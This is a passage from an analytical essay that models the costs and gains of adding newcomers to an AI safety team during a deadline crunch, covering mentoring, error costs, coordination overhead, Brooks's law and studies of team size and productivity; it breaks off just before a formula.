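In safety work, a single mistake by a newcomer can do far more harm than wasting a mentor's time, which is the worst outcome considered so far. If a newcomer writes a scoring script that marks some failed tests as passed, and nobody notices for a month, the team has to rerun the tests and recheck every decision that relied on them.

Let *q* be the extra probability, compared with giving the work to an incumbent, that a newcomer makes a serious mistake that gets past review, and let *L* be the person-weeks of work needed to fix it. The *expected error cost* per newcomer is *q* × *L*. The example's base values set this to zero because there are no data to estimate it from, so a team should subtract its own guess.

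Even if *q* is only 5%, a repair that takes ten people four weeks adds an expected repair time of two person-weeks per newcomer. This lowers the gain over 26 weeks from 13 person-weeks to 11. In an 8-week crunch, it turns a tiny gain into a loss of almost two person-weeks. The payback time rises from 7.5 weeks to 12.25, or to 10.4 if the expected repair time is one person-week.

More review lowers *q* but raises *m*. Four extra hours of review a week for each newcomer would raise *m* from 0.25 to 0.35 and take another 1.2 person-weeks over the ramp-up. At 40 person-weeks per repair, the extra review is worthwhile if it cuts *q* from 5% to below 2%. It would also lower the mentor cap, since ten mentors with twenty hours each could look after only fourteen newcomers, and only by sharing some of them. When the cap is already tight, it may be better to give newcomers work in which mistakes are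 easy to notice, such as a monitoring tool that visibly breaks. An incumbent can then make the judgements that nobody is likely to check again.

Pair programming, in which two people work together at one computer, is another way to catch mistakes early. In *Pair Programming and the Factors Affecting Brooks' Law*, Shukla (2002) used surveys and a mathematical model to study the effects of adding people to a team, and found that pairing reduced both the time spent on mentoring and the time newcomers took to learn the project. How much time a safety team would save depends on how much of their own work existing staff get done while pairing, because if they get little done, those hours are effectively mentoring.

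An estimate of the person-weeks lost to errors includes only mistakes that the team finds and repairs. If nobody finds a fault in a scoring script, the company may release a model with a dangerous ability that the team believes it lacks. Extra person-weeks of work can't make up for that, which is a reason to restrict what newcomers decide on their own, however many there are.

### Two ways to stretch the mentors

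A team that has reached its cap can try to get more out of its mentors, for example by sending all the newcomers' questions to a single incumbent, which protects everybody else from interruptions. Neil Harrison and James Coplien recommend this in their book *Organizational Patterns of Agile Software Development*. Lutz Prechelt, who brought it up in a comment on Jones's post, added that the incumbent needs broad enough knowledge of the whole project and that the newcomers need tasks almost simple enough to do alone.

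If one incumbent took all the newcomers' questions, twenty newcomers with three hours of questions each would need sixty hours a week, more than one person has. But many of the questions will be the same, and an incumbent who answers them in a group or writes the answers down might manage in forty hours, a full working week. The mentors would then spend seven hours on each newcomer instead of ten, and the whole surge would take 180 hours of incumbents' time a week instead of 200. If the person answering questions is one of the ten mentors, the other nine have enough time for up to 25 newcomers, provided that mentors can share newcomers.

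That saving is modest, because most mentoring is review, and one person cannot review the work of twenty. The team also loses someone who is hard to spare, since the person who can answer questions about every part of the project is probably the one existing staff consult too. If that person falls ill, the newcomers have nobody to ask. A team that covers both biology and cybersecurity may have nobody who can answer questions about the whole project.

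Research managers can take on some of the mentoring, as they do at MATS, where they track fellows' progress and help them when they get stuck. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so a safety team might borrow a project manager from elsewhere in the company instead of using one of its best people. But good research managers are hard to find, and they may save mentors little time. In the winter of 2023–24, the median MATS mentor reported gaining a total of four productive hours from research management over ten weeks.

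The other way is to let recent newcomers mentor the next ones. They remember what confused them and have just filled in the forms for getting access. Newcomers can also learn from each other. In the MATS alumni survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Some of the value of peers presumably lay in friendships and contacts rather than learning.

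The team loses less work when recent newcomers do the mentoring, since their own output is lower. If someone who works at 0.8 of an incumbent's rate spends a quarter of a week mentoring, the team loses 0.2 person-weeks. But recent newcomers know less, and they may pass on their own misunderstandings. Two interviewees in *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* had mentors who had been in the job for less than six months and had limited experience themselves. Suppose a second group starts after twelve weeks of a 26-week crunch, and less experienced mentors lengthen its ramp-up from twelve weeks to sixteen. Each person in the group would then add about 2.1 person-weeks, net of mentoring time, instead of the 3.4 they would add with incumbents as mentors. Any increase in undetected mistakes would reduce that further. The team can limit these losses by having recent newcomers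 teach the tools while incumbents continue to review the results. In an 8-week crunch, no newcomer finishes ramping up in time to mentor anyone else.

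## Coordination: how team size and the division of work change the cost of adding people

Coordination includes meetings, messages, reviews of each other's changes and making sure two people are not solving the same problem. It takes a little time from everybody on the team and continues until the deadline, whereas mentoring falls on a few people and ends once the newcomers have learned the job.

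### The cost of each extra pair

Suppose that both members of every pair on a team lose a share *k* of their week to coordinating with each other. In a team of *n* people, each person then loses *k*(*n* − 1) of the week and the whole team loses *kn*(*n* − 1) person-weeks every week. The incumbents were already losing *kE*(*E* − 1) among themselves. Subtracting that gives the weekly cost of adding *N* newcomers:

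*k*(*E* + *N*)(*E* + *N* − 1) − *kE*(*E* − 1) = *kN*(2*E* + *N* − 1)

At the example's assumed *k* of 0.003, or about seven minutes a week for each colleague, twenty newcomers raise the share of each incumbent's week spent on coordination from 8.7% to 14.7%. Across the whole team, the extra coordination takes 4.74 person-weeks every week, almost as much as the five that mentoring takes. But mentoring stops after twelve weeks, so over a 26-week crunch it takes 60 person-weeks, while the extra coordination takes 123.

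Total coordination time rises faster than the number of newcomers. The first newcomer adds 0.18 person-weeks of coordination per week, half of it the newcomer's own time and half spread across the thirty incumbents. The twentieth adds 0.29, because there are then 49 other people to coordinate with.

A team can estimate its own *k* by taking the share of the week that an average member spends coordinating with teammates and dividing it by the number of teammates each member has. Calendars show meetings but not interruptions, so an estimate based on calendars alone will be too low.

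Some of the disruption may come all at once, when people join. Gren (2019), in *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law*, adds a psychological reason to Brooks's three. According to research on group development, a group has to settle its roles, goals and unwritten rules before it works well, and it returns to an earlier stage when its membership changes. Gren argues that a team under time pressure may not have time to bring a newcomer into the group. He offers no measurements of teams that grew late in a project, and *k* does not include this setback. If he is right, a team should take its newcomers in one batch rather than a few every week.

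### Amdahl's law and the universal scalability law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, describes how much faster a job gets done when more processors share it. Let *s* be the share of the job that has to proceed one step at a time, and suppose that the workers can split the rest perfectly. Then *n* workers finish

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times as fast as one. Even a small *s* matters in a large team. If *s* is 2%, thirty people work 19 times as fast as one person and fifty people work 25 times as fast, so two thirds more staff bring one third more speed. No team, however large, can work more than 50 times as fast.

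Under Amdahl's law, an extra person may achieve very little but never does harm. Neil Gunther, who writes about computer performance, added a term for the cost of exchanges between pairs. His universal scalability law gives the speed of *n* workers, relative to one, as

*n* ÷ (1 + *a*(*n* − 1) + *bn*(*n* − 1)),

where *a* stands for the work that people cannot share and *b* for the cost of each pair. When *b* is above zero, speed reaches a peak and then falls. With *a* at 0.02 and *b* at 0.0005, for instance, thirty people work 14.9 times as fast as one person. The peak comes at 44 people, who work 15.7 times as fast, and a team of sixty is slower than that.

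Gunther's *Modeling the Mythical Man-Month* (2007) applies the law to programmers. Round-table meetings, in which everybody stops work to report or listen, set a minimum length for the project, as indivisible work does in Amdahl's law. One-to-one conversations eventually make the project longer with each person who joins. When conversations took about fifteen minutes of every hour, the best number of programmers was between two and three. Gunther chose these values to illustrate the law and did not fit them to real projects. One reader objected that a project needs enough programmers to catch each other's errors, which matters at least as much in safety work.

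The coordination formula used here includes a simpler form of Gunther's pairwise overhead. It leaves out work that can't be divided, so it applies only if newcomers get tasks that people can divide among themselves.

With *k* at 0.003, coordination alone would not make a team of fifty too large. Twenty extra people who needed no training would add 15.3 person-weeks of work every week, and total output would keep rising until the team had about 167 members. Adding people is difficult in a crunch because newcomers take up coordination time from their first day, when they produce almost nothing.

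### Team size and output in open-source projects

Most of the recent evidence on team size comes from open-source software, because its public records show who changed what and when, but the results conflict.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 software projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They compared the number of active developers in each five-day window with the number of commits (sets of changes saved to the shared code). On average, output grew as the number of active developers to the power of 4/3, so twice as many people made about 2.5 times as many commits. The exponent varied widely between projects, and the effect appeared mostly in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers.

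Sornette and colleagues proposed two explanations. One person's change can prompt another's, as when somebody notices a bug and fixes it. And since a few people do most of the work in open source, a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Neither explanation gives a safety team much reason to expect the same benefit. A commit that repairs a colleague's mistake counts as output, though a more careful team would not have needed it, and a manager who adds twenty people of ordinary ability cannot rely on one of them being exceptional. The count of active developers also leaves out anyone who made no commit in those five days, so a team looks more productive than it is when some members spend the whole week in meetings.

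Ingo Scholtes and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from 58 projects, all with more than 50 contributors. They measured output by the number of characters changed and counted as team members everyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that they found output per team member was proportional to team size to the power of −0.86. At that rate, doubling a team cuts each member's output by 45% and raises the team's total output by only 10%. But this count makes a project with many occasional contributors look large even if few of them are working in a given week, which would exaggerate the fall in output per member.

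Maillart and Sornette, who helped write the first study, replied that both results might be right for projects of different sizes. Their result held for up to 30 to 50 people working at the same time, while Scholtes and colleagues had deliberately chosen larger projects. Maillart and Sornette also objected to using averages, because averages mean little when a few people do most of the work.

Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying each research group's method to the other group's projects. The choice of projects explained only part of the disagreement, and the methods seem to have mattered more. Sornette and colleagues had apparently kept only the periods with a statistically strong link between team size and output, which raised the average by removing periods in which extra people made almost no difference. The first days of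 a project strongly influenced Scholtes and colleagues' result, possibly because founders often begin by uploading a lot of existing code, which makes a tiny team look extraordinarily productive.

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) examined 201 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The researchers grouped projects by size, from 2 members to 1,711, and sampled from each group so that small projects would not dominate. They measured output per person over 42-week periods in eight ways, including commits, lines changed and code complexity. Output per person fell with team size on all eight measures, but team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation, so many small teams did worse than large ones.

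They then controlled for how many colleagues' code each developer edited and how much of the editing was of other people's code. With these controls, doubling a team was associated with a 22 to 30% fall in output per person. Without them, their coefficients imply a fall of 13 to 21%. The second range may be closer to what a manager would see, since patterns of collaboration usually change as a team grows.

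Output was lower where people did more of their editing in other people's code. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) had already found the same for individual developers. But people who edited code from a larger number of colleagues tended to produce more, so contact with colleagues doesn't only reduce output. Gote and colleagues suggest giving separate modules to separate sub-teams, though they did not test this.

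The number of colleagues whose code a developer edited rose with team size in smaller projects and levelled off at about fifty people. If safety teams behave similarly, the formula will overstate the coordination burden in teams much larger than the example's, because it has everyone coordinating with everyone else.

All these studies rely on software to extract the records, and the tools differ in which changes they count and how they recognize one person who uses two email addresses. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated the main analysis of the GitHub study with four tools on ten of its projects. All four showed lower output per person in larger teams, but the size of the fall was less certain. When output was measured by changes in the number of functions (named blocks of code), doubling a team was associated with a fall of 30% in the original data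 for those ten projects and 46 to 48% in the newly extracted data. Hoess and colleagues had to reconstruct part of the original analysis, which may explain some of this difference. The effect of working with more colleagues changed direction with one tool. The replication makes it unlikely that a faulty tool produced the main result, but it cannot show that larger teams caused the lower output, because all four tools used the same project histories.

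### What this implies for *k*

With the example's *k* of 0.003, each person's output falls by about 10% when a team doubles from 30 to 60. Matching the larger falls in the GitHub study would require a *k* between 0.004 and 0.008.

Using those values directly as *k* would count some losses twice. The open-source figures reflect everything that makes people in larger projects less productive, including newcomers still learning and experienced people helping them. The estimate already subtracts the losses from learning and helping through *r*, *p* and *m*.

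Cause and effect are also hard to separate. As a successful project ages, it attracts contributors and accumulates code that is harder to change, so its output per person could fall even if coordination took no time. In the short windows that Sornette and colleagues used, the bias could instead make larger teams look more productive, since a busy week before a release increases both the number of active developers and the number of commits.

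Open-source contributors mostly choose their own tasks, come and go as they like, and may give a project an hour a month. Members of a safety team work full time on assigned tasks and can settle questions in person. That should make coordination easier, but a safety team also has to agree on a common conclusion, which many open-source contributors never need to do. Counting changes to code would also miss most of what a safety team produces.

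Evidence from companies is less clear. Gut and Goldman describe an analysis of industry software projects by Lavazza and colleagues, which measured output by the functions the software provides. In most cases, the analysis found no statistically reliable advantage or disadvantage of scale. More than half of the records were too poor to use, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

The evidence therefore supports a *k* above zero for a team in which everybody works on the same thing, but it does not determine the value. With the example's other assumptions, adding twenty newcomers in a twelve-week crunch breaks even at a *k* of 0.0019, or about four and a half minutes per colleague each week. The team gains about 17 person-weeks at a *k* of 0.001 and loses about 78 at 0.006.

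### Which safety tasks divide well

A useful test of how well a task divides is whether two people could work on it for a week without needing each other's results. No one seems to have measured how well safety tasks divide, so the table is based on judgement.

| Task | How well it divides | What limits the benefit of extra people |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling transcripts as harmful or harmless | Very well | Everybody has to apply the same criteria |
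| Running evaluations | Well | Computing time, and faults in shared test software |
| Triaging alerts from a monitoring system | Well | Several alerts may belong to one incident |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Well | Testers find the same weaknesses |
| Designing one mitigation | Badly | A change to one part affects the others |
| Writing one safety argument | Badly | Each claim depends on the rest of the evidence |
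| Deciding on a release | Hardly at all | The people deciding must know all the evidence |

Even work that divides well has diminishing returns. Suppose each red-teamer has a 10% chance of finding a particular weakness, independently of the others. Ten people have a 65% chance of finding it, and twenty have an 88% chance. If the weakness is rare and each tester has only a 1% chance, the same doubling raises the chance from 10% to 18%. Extra testers are most useful for finding obscure weaknesses, provided they try different things. Twenty newcomers working from the same list of known attacks would mostly duplicate each other's work.

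Labelling and triage need some joint work at the start. If two people disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer, the team has to settle the criteria before it divides thousands of transcripts among twenty people. A sensible check is to have several people label the same small sample and compare their labels.

For the work in the bottom half of the table, the main drawback of adding a person is the time needed to explain the whole problem. A safety argument, which sets out why a model is safe enough to release, may combine test results, the expected behaviour of safeguards and assumptions about attackers. If one author assumes that a monitor catches most attacks and another finds that it doesn't, both may have to rewrite their parts. Newcomers can still rerun calculations or check that each claim matches its evidence, but two or three existing team members should probably do the writing.

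Most crunches include both kinds of task, often in sequence. Suppose a release requires 240 person-weeks of evaluations, followed by four weeks in which a few people write the safety argument and management decides whether to release. If we ignore training and coordination, thirty people would finish the evaluations in eight weeks and the whole process in twelve. Sixty people would need four weeks for the evaluations and eight in total, so doubling the team would save a third of the time rather than half.

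### Pods

A *pod* is a small group with its own piece of work. Its newcomers coordinate only with each other and with the incumbent who leads it. In a twelve-week crunch, the example team could have each of its ten mentors lead a pod with two newcomers, while the other twenty incumbents carry on as before. The table uses the example's assumed values to compare this with adding the same twenty newcomers to one undivided team, in person-weeks over the whole crunch.

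| | Undivided team | Ten pods |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' output | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Mentoring | −60.0 | −60.0 |
| Extra coordination | −56.9 | −2.2 |
| Net gain | −20.9 | 33.8 |

The newcomers are equally able and need the same mentoring in both cases, but each must coordinate with 49 colleagues in the undivided team and only two in a pod. That difference turns a loss of about 21 person-weeks into a gain of about 34.

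The comparison is somewhat unfair to the undivided team because the formula counts an hour lost by a newcomer the same as an hour lost by an incumbent, even though newcomers produce less per hour, especially at first. If the formula valued newcomers' lost time at their actual rate of output, the undivided team would roughly break even and the pods would gain about 35 person-weeks. The estimate still uses the simpler formula because it is more cautious and because meetings also take newcomers away from learning the job.

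This estimate probably overstates the gain from pods, because it assumes that the two newcomers in each pod spend only seven minutes a week on each other, which is very little for people who share a task. If they spent two hours a week instead, the gain would fall from 34 to about 23 person-weeks.

Pods also depend on work that can be separated from the rest of the team's. For each incumbent outside the pod with whom a newcomer has to coordinate, the two together lose 0.07 person-weeks over the crunch. The total gain falls to about 27 person-weeks with five such contacts per newcomer and 19 with ten, and it disappears with about 23. A few outside contacts do little harm, but newcomers who need most of the team are not really working in a pod.

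Each pod also needs to know what it must deliver, in what format and by when, and which shared tools it may change. If five incumbents spend a week working this out, the team loses five person-weeks. If they leave it until the newcomers arrive, and the newcomers spend their first week waiting for a plan with nothing to learn and no mentoring, the gain falls by another ten person-weeks. This is because the newcomers start a week late and so lose a week at the end of the crunch, when they would have been most productive.

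The third assumption is that the pieces fit together with little rework. If the team has to redo 10% of what the newcomers produce, the gain falls from 34 person-weeks to 24. At 35%, nothing is left. Evaluation work could easily need redoing if two pods used different versions of a model or scored refusals differently, because their results wouldn't be comparable. A trial merge after two or three weeks would reveal such differences while they are still easy to fix.

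Merging also takes time at the end. If the safety argument needs the last four weeks of a twelve-week crunch, evaluation results are useful only if they arrive in the first eight. With *r* at twelve weeks, the pods would then gain about one person-week. Engineers from the same company with a well-defined task and a four-week ramp-up would still gain about 75 person-weeks. A team should therefore count *T* to the date it needs the newcomers' results, which may be well before the official deadline.

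Small separate groups can miss problems that a connected team would notice. Two pods may each see an odd result that looks harmless alone, when both results point to the same problem. The team could ask one incumbent to read every pod's results full time, which would take twelve person-weeks. That would still leave a gain of about 22 person-weeks, and each pod would have a second experienced person to catch its leader's mistakes.

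If the incumbents' work is just as separable, the team should consider dividing it first. If thirty incumbents split into ten independent groups of three, each would coordinate with two colleagues instead of 29. Over twelve weeks this would save about 29 person-weeks, nearly as much as the pods gain, without adding anyone. Few safety teams could divide themselves so completely, because incumbents do most of the work that connects the parts. But a team that spends much of its week in meetings may be able to recover some of that time by dividing its work before it asks for more people.

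## Earlier models of late staffing and their tests against project data

Researchers began simulating late software projects in the 1980s. Their models have the same elements as this estimate, but they usually fix the amount of work and calculate the finish date, while in a crunch the date is fixed and the amount of finished work varies. The results still apply, because if adding people makes a project finish earlier, they must have contributed more work by that earlier date than the team lost by taking them on.

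### A small simulation of Brooks's law

The simplest of these models is usually associated with Raymond Madachy, who includes a Brooks's law example in the first chapter of his textbook on software process simulation. It is a *system dynamics* model, which treats people and work as quantities that flow from one pool to another and recalculates them day by day. Smallshire builds a version of it one assumption at a time in *Predictive Models of Development Teams and the Systems They Build*.

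The project consists of 500 function points, a measure of how much the software does for its users. Twenty people each complete a nominal 0.1 function points a day. Newcomers work at 0.8 of the nominal rate and experienced people at 1.2. A newcomer becomes experienced after 20 days and until then takes a quarter of an experienced person's time. Coordination then lowers everybody's output by a share that grows with the square of the team's size *n*, an assumption Smallshire takes from earlier work by Tarek Abdel-Hamid. The team's daily output is

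0.1 × (1 − *cn*²) × (0.8 × newcomers + 1.2 × (experienced people − newcomers/4)).

With *c* at 0.0006, the formula reproduces Smallshire's completion times to within a day.

| What the simulation includes | Days to finish |
|---|---|
| Twenty people at the nominal rate | 250 |
| Twenty newcomers who never improve | 313 |
| Twenty newcomers who become experienced after 20 days | 215 |
| The same, with training time | 220 |
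| The same, with training time and coordination | 286 |
| Five more people on day 110 | 283 |
| Ten more people on day 110 | 307 |

Training adds five days to the project and coordination adds 66. Twenty people lose 24% of their time to coordination, twenty-five lose 37.5% and thirty lose 54%. With these losses, thirty experienced people produce less than twenty do, so adding ten people to a team of twenty would delay the project however early they joined. Total output is highest with 23 or 24 people.

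Adding five people on day 110 brings completion forward by only three days. The newcomers slow the project at first and need about 85 days to make up for it, and if they joined after about day 200 they would delay completion. In a separate set of runs, adding people shortened the project from 288 days to 287 but raised total effort by 15%, from 5,760 person-days to 6,625.

These results depend heavily on the coordination term, which differs greatly between versions of the model. McGill University's course exercise *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development Processes* has the same training time and relative productivities but starts with three experienced people and sets *c* at 0.01, about seventeen times Smallshire's value. Students work out the effect of adding two or five people after 100 days. If each person's nominal rate is 0.3 function points a day, as in the first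 part of the exercise, the project takes about 509 days with nobody added, 402 with two newcomers and 495 with five.

A *c* of 0.01 can be reasonable only for a very small team, since ten people would spend all their time coordinating. The exercise calls the formula naive and notes that more realistic models use tables built from measurements. Smallshire's program uses a table, and stopped with an error when the simulated team reached about 35 people, which was outside the table's range. Smallshire welcomed this as protection against extrapolating too far. Adding five people to a safety team of thirty would bring it to the edge of that range.

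### Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's model of a NASA project

Abdel-Hamid developed a much larger model in the 1980s and described it in a 1991 book with Stuart Madnick. The model draws on a field study of project managers in five organizations and contains more than 100 causal links. Besides training and coordination, it includes errors, rework and the decisions of managers, who may hire more people or extend the schedule when a project falls behind. It also limits hiring to the largest workforce that managers believe their experienced staff can handle. This limit plays the same role as the mentor cap.

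Abdel-Hamid tested the model on a NASA project that was not used to build it. The project, DE-A, was software for controlling a satellite and processing its data. *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) reports that NASA planned for 16,000 instructions of code, 1,100 person-days of effort and 320 working days. The team delivered 24,400 instructions after 2,200 person-days and 380 working days.

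The DE-A project resembles a safety crunch more closely than most. The software had to be finished 90 days before the satellite's launch, and NASA would not tolerate a serious delay. As the project grew, managers kept to the original schedule and added staff. Most projects shrink their staff as they approach final testing, but DE-A hired heavily late in the project. The model reproduced both the rising headcount and the final cost and schedule.

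The figures do not show whether the late hires helped. Effort doubled partly because the software turned out to be 52% larger than planned. Effort per instruction also rose, by 31%, but this could be due to harder code or a poor first estimate as well as the extra work created by adding people. A simulation can separate these causes by changing only the staffing. In *The dynamics of software project staffing* (1989), Abdel-Hamid used the model to test how far people could substitute for time on a real project. He and Madnick concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always make it later. In Smallshire's run with five extra people, for example, the project costs more and finishes slightly sooner.

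Abdel-Hamid (1989), in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, found that the rates at which staff leave, join and settle in can increase a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%. For a safety team in a crunch, the extra effort matters more than the extra salary, because existing staff supply part of that effort.

One matching project is limited evidence for a model with so many links, since different sets of assumptions might produce the same curves. System dynamics researchers disagreed about how to test such models. Stephan (1992), in *The Use of Statistical Measures to Validate System Dynamics Models*, applied statistical tests to this model in response to criticism that the field's validation methods were too informal. Madachy (1996), in *Modeling Software Processes with System Dynamics*, called validation controversial and complained that people often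 confused predicting an exact figure with understanding a process. The NASA work is good evidence that the timing of newcomers matters, but it would be unwise to take a figure for a safety team's coordination overhead from it.

In a later simulation study, *Impact of personnel factors on the recovery of delayed software projects*, Farshchi, Jusoh and Murad (2012) found that adding people could significantly speed up a late project if they had enough skill and experience. This agrees with the large differences in how long newcomers take to make up for the time the team spends on them. A transferred engineer with a well-defined task does so much sooner than somebody new to both the field and the company.

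Richard Stutzke offered a simpler calculation in *A Mathematical Expression of Brooks's Law* (1994). His formula compares the work newcomers contribute in the time remaining with the work their mentors give up, as does Derek Jones's later condition for when newcomers make up for the time spent training them. Brooks discussed Stutzke's formula in the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*. Stutzke checked it against a project that doubled its staff partway through and still met its original schedule, so a large surge can work. He also advised latecomers to work within the team's existing process and not try to improve it. A safety team might find it hard to ask this of an experienced researcher, whose criticism of the process may be valuable, but it could postpone any changes until after the deadline.

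### Work that has to wait for other work

Extra people can also be idle because the tasks they could do are not ready. Hsia, Hsu and Kung examined this in a 1999 simulation that included the order in which tasks had to be done. According to Wikipedia, they too found that adding people always raises the cost but does not always delay the project. Whether it does depends on how many tasks have to wait for others.

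In Madachy's *Software Process Concurrence*, a team describes such constraints by estimating, for each stage of a project, how much of the next stage can begin once a given share of the current one is finished. When a team translates an existing program into another language, almost everybody can start at once because each person can take a separate piece. In a ten-storey building, the first floor has to be built before the second. New software usually falls between these two cases, because a small core of design decisions must be made before most of the other work.

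Madachy gives the example of a website where employees can see and update their personnel records. Designers can work on only 26% of the design when analysts have released 55% of the requirements, and on 79% when analysts have released 85%. If all the designers arrive at the start, they therefore spend much of their time waiting. He recommends having more of the analysts at the beginning and bringing in the other staff as their tasks become ready.

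Safety teams can have the same difficulty. If twenty newcomers arrive and incumbents have prepared work for only eight, the other twelve will wait or invent tasks that may not fit the plan. The estimate of net gain assumes that each newcomer has something to do from the first day. A team lead can check this by listing the tasks that are ready and estimating how many people they would occupy.

The staffing models also assume that the people in charge know how much work is left. Steve McConnell thinks they usually don't.

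### McConnell's objection

McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed*, argues that managers blame Brooks's law for delays that come from bad planning. In his hypothetical example, the manager of a twelve-month project adds two people in month 11 and moves the release to month 14, but the team finishes in month 16. Nobody can tell from the missed date whether the project would have finished sooner without the two newcomers, because that date was itself a guess. According to a survey McConnell cites, business systems at the time overran their original schedules by an average of 120%.

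In his view, most teams also believe they are 90% finished during the last half of the project. Abdel-Hamid's field studies suggest that this happens because managers tend to measure early progress by the time and money spent, so their reports repeat the original plan until the product is far enough along for them to see what is missing.

McConnell also thinks that Brooks exaggerated how much time training takes. In Brooks's example, three people work for two months before two more join, and each newcomer needs a month of training. McConnell calls this "absurdly conservative", since three people could hardly have done enough in two months to take a month to explain. He gives no measurements. Judging by the studies of new hires at Microsoft and elsewhere, a month seems short for learning a large system, but those studies measured how long people took to become productive, while McConnell was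 asking how much of their colleagues' time they used. McConnell's view of training is about right in Smallshire's simulation, where training adds only five days, but ten newcomers still delay the project because of coordination.

The argument about time is stronger, provided the deadline can slip. Suppose a manager believes three weeks remain when 26 really do. With the example's assumed values, and before counting coordination, a newcomer who joins now would reduce the team's output by 0.45 person-weeks over three weeks but increase it by 13 over 26. Wrongly turning newcomers away therefore loses much more work than wrongly accepting them. Given the overruns McConnell describes, it makes sense for a manager of a late commercial project to add people even after being told that the end is near.

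McConnell's advice becomes harmful when the date cannot move, because it counts on work that newcomers would do after the deadline. If a safety team discovers three weeks before a launch that it has six months of evaluations left, it still has only three weeks, and newcomers would reduce how much it finishes in that time. The team can only drop some evaluations, find people who need almost no training, or persuade management to delay.

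A team has reason to check whether its deadline is really fixed. DE-A had to meet a satellite launch date and its management resisted delay, but it still finished 60 working days (twelve weeks) late. In the example, a newcomer who joined such a project eight weeks before its planned end would have gained 8.2 person-weeks by the actual end, instead of 0.13. A team that thinks a delay is likely could add a few people as insurance. However, if management postpones a launch whenever the safety work is unfinished, the team is not in a crunch as defined here, and it should say so when it asks for staff.

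Bertrand Meyer shares McConnell's doubts about the law. In Communications of the ACM (2019), he dismissed it as an old saw, but agreed that 36 people cannot do in a month what three people do in a year. McConnell accepts that every project reaches a point after which new staff do harm. He thinks this point comes later than Brooks suggested, especially in well-run projects, whose documentation makes training quicker and whose designs are easier to divide. A safety team can improve its documentation and project designs before newcomers arrive.

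### QSM's data on heavily staffed projects

Data on completed projects provide a different check, because they reflect whatever the simulations leave out. Quantitative Software Management (QSM) keeps a database of more than 13,000 completed software projects. It also sells tools and services for estimating and tracking projects, so it has a commercial interest when its articles warn managers against making staffing decisions without good estimates.

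In *Haste Makes Waste When You Over-Staff to Achieve Schedule Compression*, QSM compared teams of about five people or fewer with teams of twenty or more. For an information system of 100,000 lines of code, a typical team of 32 used 178 person-months of effort, while a team of four used 24.5. The larger team finished about one week sooner but created more than five times as many defects. QSM thinks fixing them used up most of the time the extra people should have saved.

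Project Times' *Adding Manpower to a Late Software Project Makes it Later*, by Kate Armel and Donald Beckett of QSM, compares large projects that had unusually many staff with projects that had average staffing. The heavily staffed projects finished on or ahead of the average schedule at sizes up to 100,000 lines of code. Beyond that size the advantage disappeared, although on the whole these projects did not take notably longer than average. They had more defects for their size, and their cost ranged from three times the average at 50,000 lines to almost eight times at a million. Armel and Beckett say it is hard to tell whether adding staff to a late project only makes it later.

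Their caution is justified, because comparing large teams with small ones provides little evidence about the effect of people who join late. A team that had thirty people from the beginning did not have to train ten of them in its last two months. Companies may also assign more people to difficult or urgent projects, which would have had more defects and higher costs however they were staffed. Two programs with the same number of lines can differ greatly in difficulty. The results are consistent with Gote and colleagues' finding that output per person was lower in larger open-source teams.

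In another QSM article, a modelled project takes 8.1 months and 44 person-months of effort, with a peak staff of 7.2. Shortening it by 10% raises the effort by 41% and the peak staff by 56%. If the same proportions applied to a team of thirty, it would need about 17 more people to finish 10% sooner. This scaling is crude. The figures also assume staff planned in advance, so a late surge would probably do worse.

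The defects QSM counted in system testing are the most worrying part of its results for a safety team. The estimate's base values leave out serious mistakes. If a surge increases their number even half as much as QSM's figures suggest, the true gain would be well below the calculated one.

### What carries over to safety work

The models support the structure of this estimate more than its numbers. The table compares the assumptions in Smallshire's simulation with those for the example team, treating an experienced person in the simulation as an incumbent and five days as a week.

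| Assumption | Smallshire's simulation | Example team |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's output on the first day, as a share of an incumbent's | 67% | 0% |
| Newcomer's output after ramp-up, as a share of an incumbent's | 100% | 80% |
| Ramp-up time | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Mentoring for each newcomer, in total | 1 person-week | 3 person-weeks |
| Time each person on a team of thirty loses to coordination | 54% | 8.7% |

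Before accounting for coordination, each newcomer in the simulation would add nearly 6 person-weeks over an 8-week crunch, compared with 0.13 in the example. Transferred engineers doing familiar work might be this productive on a safety team, but hardly anybody can interpret evaluations at two thirds of an incumbent's rate on the first day.

Its coordination term is far more severe. It puts thirty people above the most productive size, so any team of thirty should add no newcomers and should even send six people away. That is hard to believe of a team whose work includes thousands of transcripts that people can review separately. Even a *k* of 0.008, the highest value that the GitHub data seemed to support, would mean that each of thirty people lost 23% of the week. The worked estimate therefore keeps its own smaller value of *k*, which remains an assumption.

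The scope of safety work is also harder to fix in advance than that of these projects. The simulated project has exactly 500 function points to complete. A safety team may plan forty evaluations, find a suspicious result in the third and need ten more to understand it. This is partly a difference of degree, since DE-A's software also grew by half, but NASA knew what the satellite had to do. Incumbents usually have to investigate unexpected results, so if they are also mentors, newcomers lose their help while the remaining work is growing.

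A safety team's output is also harder to measure than a software team's. A function point that does not work will often fail a test, so the software team can subtract it from its progress. A safety team can count the evaluations it has run, but an evaluation that misses a dangerous ability adds as much to the count as one that finds it. Net gain in person-weeks has the same weakness, because it measures how much work the team does, not how much that work reduces the risk. Twenty extra person-weeks of repeating familiar tests might reduce the risk less than one week in which an experienced researcher works out what those tests cannot detect.

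## A worked estimate for a team of thirty

One formula can combine a newcomer's output with the mentoring and coordination they require. For a crunch at least as long as the ramp-up, the net gain from *N* newcomers is

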